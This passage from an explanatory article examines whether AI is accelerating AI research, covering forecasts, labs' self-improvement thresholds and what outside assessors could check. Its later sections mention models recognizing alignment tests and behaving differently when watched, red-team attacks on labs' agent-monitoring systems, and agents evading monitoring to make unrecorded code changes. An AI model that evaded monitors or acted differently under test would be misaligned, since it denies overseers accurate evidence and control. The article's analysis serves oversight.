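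The laboratory would also have to record how much labor and computing power each gain took. It could slow down even with a better model if the next gain were much harder to find, or speed up without any feedback if it doubled its computing power during the test.

### How fast it could go

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that the finding is more dramatic than it sounds. She works backward from a doubled pace to infer how much AI must be helping each researcher.

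A model's ability depends on training compute and on how efficiently algorithms use it. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training compute still contributes one unit, algorithms must now contribute three, triple their earlier rate, for overall progress to double from two units to four. Under slightly different assumptions, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it comes from AI.

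Better algorithms require both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power available for experiments doesn't change, researchers have to become four times as productive to double progress in algorithms and nine times as productive to triple it. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so researchers need even larger productivity gains. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. In informal reports, the company's staff put the figure at about 12.

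Under Kwa's formula, a 3.5-fold gain in productivity is enough to double the pace of progress. Cotra's method requires a larger gain, mainly because its first step treats training compute as a separate source of progress that AI researchers don't speed up. By that method, Kwa's 2.5-fold gain would have sped up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3. So either AI's help grew very quickly in the second half of 2026, or one of the two models is wrong, or AI has not doubled Anthropic's pace.

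Cotra then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounds. Better models would speed up researchers more, who would then build better models sooner. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that METR's estimate is roughly right, that AI is the main cause, and that each new model will add about as much speed as past ones did. It also assumes that researchers will have enough computing power to test a growing number of ideas, and that good ideas won't run out. METR found no obvious bottlenecks, but this supports the last two assumptions for about a year at most.

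Another extrapolation, by the writer Benjamin Todd and quoted by Mowshowitz, gives a slightly later date. It uses Anthropic's internal data to project that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and possibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

People who expect slower progress can accept that AI helps a lot. AI helps most with coding, and once coding is much faster, other parts of research take up most of the time. AI also learns tasks with clear answers most easily, so AECI may overstate progress on deciding what to study or working out why a large training run failed. In April 2026, Anthropic itself said that AI had sped up engineering more than research judgement.

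In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Such a forecast is consistent with METR's measurements, which cover about a year, but it implies that the recent pace is a poor guide to the next ten years.

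However, when recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. One large underestimate doesn't show that the next forecast will also be too low, but it weakens the case for being confident that progress will be slow.

### Where laboratories draw the line

Several laboratories have defined a level of AI-driven progress at which they would take extra precautions. Anthropic's threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause.

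Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly. In August, it said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

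In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, AI reaches the "high" level when it helps every researcher as much as a capable research engineer would. It reaches the "critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has two levels. AI reaches one when it accelerates AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the other when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves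 AI, at a similar cost.

Pachocki has since proposed a different kind of limit for the whole industry. Laboratories would agree not to go past a certain level of ability, based on loss and other measurements, until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki expects important new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, a range specific to OpenAI's way of measuring loss.

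Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people. The company wrote in June that "we are not there yet."

These definitions test different parts of the argument for compounding:

| Definition | Premises it tests | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI has doubled the pace of progress | Competence and self-application, through their combined effect | Access, aims, and whether returns will hold up |
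| OpenAI, high: help equal to a research engineer | Competence in engineering | The other five premises |
| OpenAI, critical: superhuman scientist, or progress five times as fast | Competence. The measure of speed also tests resources and, for a few months, returns | Aims, and longer-term returns |
| Google DeepMind: substantially faster progress | Competence and self-application, but with no exact figure | Access, aims, and whether returns will hold up |
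| Google DeepMind: AI can do any improvement team's work | Competence, judgement of results, and part of resources | Aims and returns |
| OpenAI's proposed limit on loss | None directly | Who or what produced the progress |
| Anthropic: AI builds its successor alone | Access, competence and judgement of results | Aims and returns. It takes enough computing power for granted |

None of the definitions covers whether an AI system would keep its aims through the process. A laboratory could meet every one of them whether or not its models cared about what its staff wanted.

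Full recursive self-improvement is also a late point at which to act. An AI system that built its successor with one hour of human help would not meet Anthropic's definition, even though progress could already be extremely fast. METR (2026) similarly criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated all of it.

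A threshold based on speed avoids this mistake, but it counts only the speedup that comes from AI. Kwa considers a case in which researchers become 3.5 times as productive while the laboratory's computing power grows eightfold in two years. By Greenblatt's formula, AI alone doubles the speed of research, and the added computing power multiplies that speed by about 2.5. Research is then about five times as fast as before, but only the doubling from AI counts toward Anthropic's threshold, which it just reaches. People who have to keep up with the laboratory would face the fivefold pace whatever its cause.

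Pachocki's limit would cover this case because it applies "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process." It would not show whether progress was leading to further progress.

### What outsiders could check

An outside assessor could look for evidence about each premise separately. To assess access, they would need records of which AI systems can change training code, start large experiments or approve changes, and how often they do so without human involvement. A model that writes 80 percent of the code has much less access than one that also decides what to train.

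The assessor can test competence by giving models real research tasks. Anthropic already scores how well its models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites scores of 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, and 62.8 percent for an unreleased model. The unreleased model was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, a broader measure. A model can therefore become considerably better at AI research with little change in its general score, and an assessor who relied on general benchmarks would miss the improvement.

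Self-application is easiest to see in records of which model did which work. The assessor could measure how soon each new model replaces its predecessor in research, and whether it saves more time. The same records also provide evidence about returns and resources if they show how much labor, computing power and waiting each improvement took.

Judgement is the hardest premise to observe. Counting how often people later reverse changes that AI had approved would reveal mistakes about ability, but mistakes about aims might not show up in that count. Models may also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. In work listed among METR's notes, researchers compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model has the aims its developers intended) with 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models increasingly recognize the alignment tests, often because the situation looks fake.

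So far, outside assessors have mostly reviewed laboratories' reports and tested their safeguards. METR lists several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It also had one person spend three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, did the same at OpenAI, and both tests found new vulnerabilities. These tests matter for self-improvement because an agent that can evade monitoring could make unrecorded changes to the laboratory's code.

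Outside assessors have only recently begun to get longer access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations to place assessors inside the company. Assessors with longer access could track the same measurements across successive models, which a test for compounding requires and a single visit doesn't allow. But OpenAI can redact confidential information from what its assessors publish, and Anthropic can require redactions. The public may then get a conclusion without most of the evidence for it, as with METR's report on Anthropic.

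Anthropic has also tried slowing the loop. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable. During those two weeks, staff can study the new model while the previous one continues the research.

The wait slows self-application by delaying when an improvement starts to help find the next one. If a new model arrives every three months, a two-week wait is about 15 percent of the cycle, and the old model keeps working in the meantime, so the effect is small. If models arrived every four weeks, the same wait would take up half the cycle. It would also set a minimum time between generations, which by Ord's argument is enough to prevent infinite growth but not very fast growth. Whether two weeks is long enough to find a serious problem depends on the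 tests that people can run in that time.
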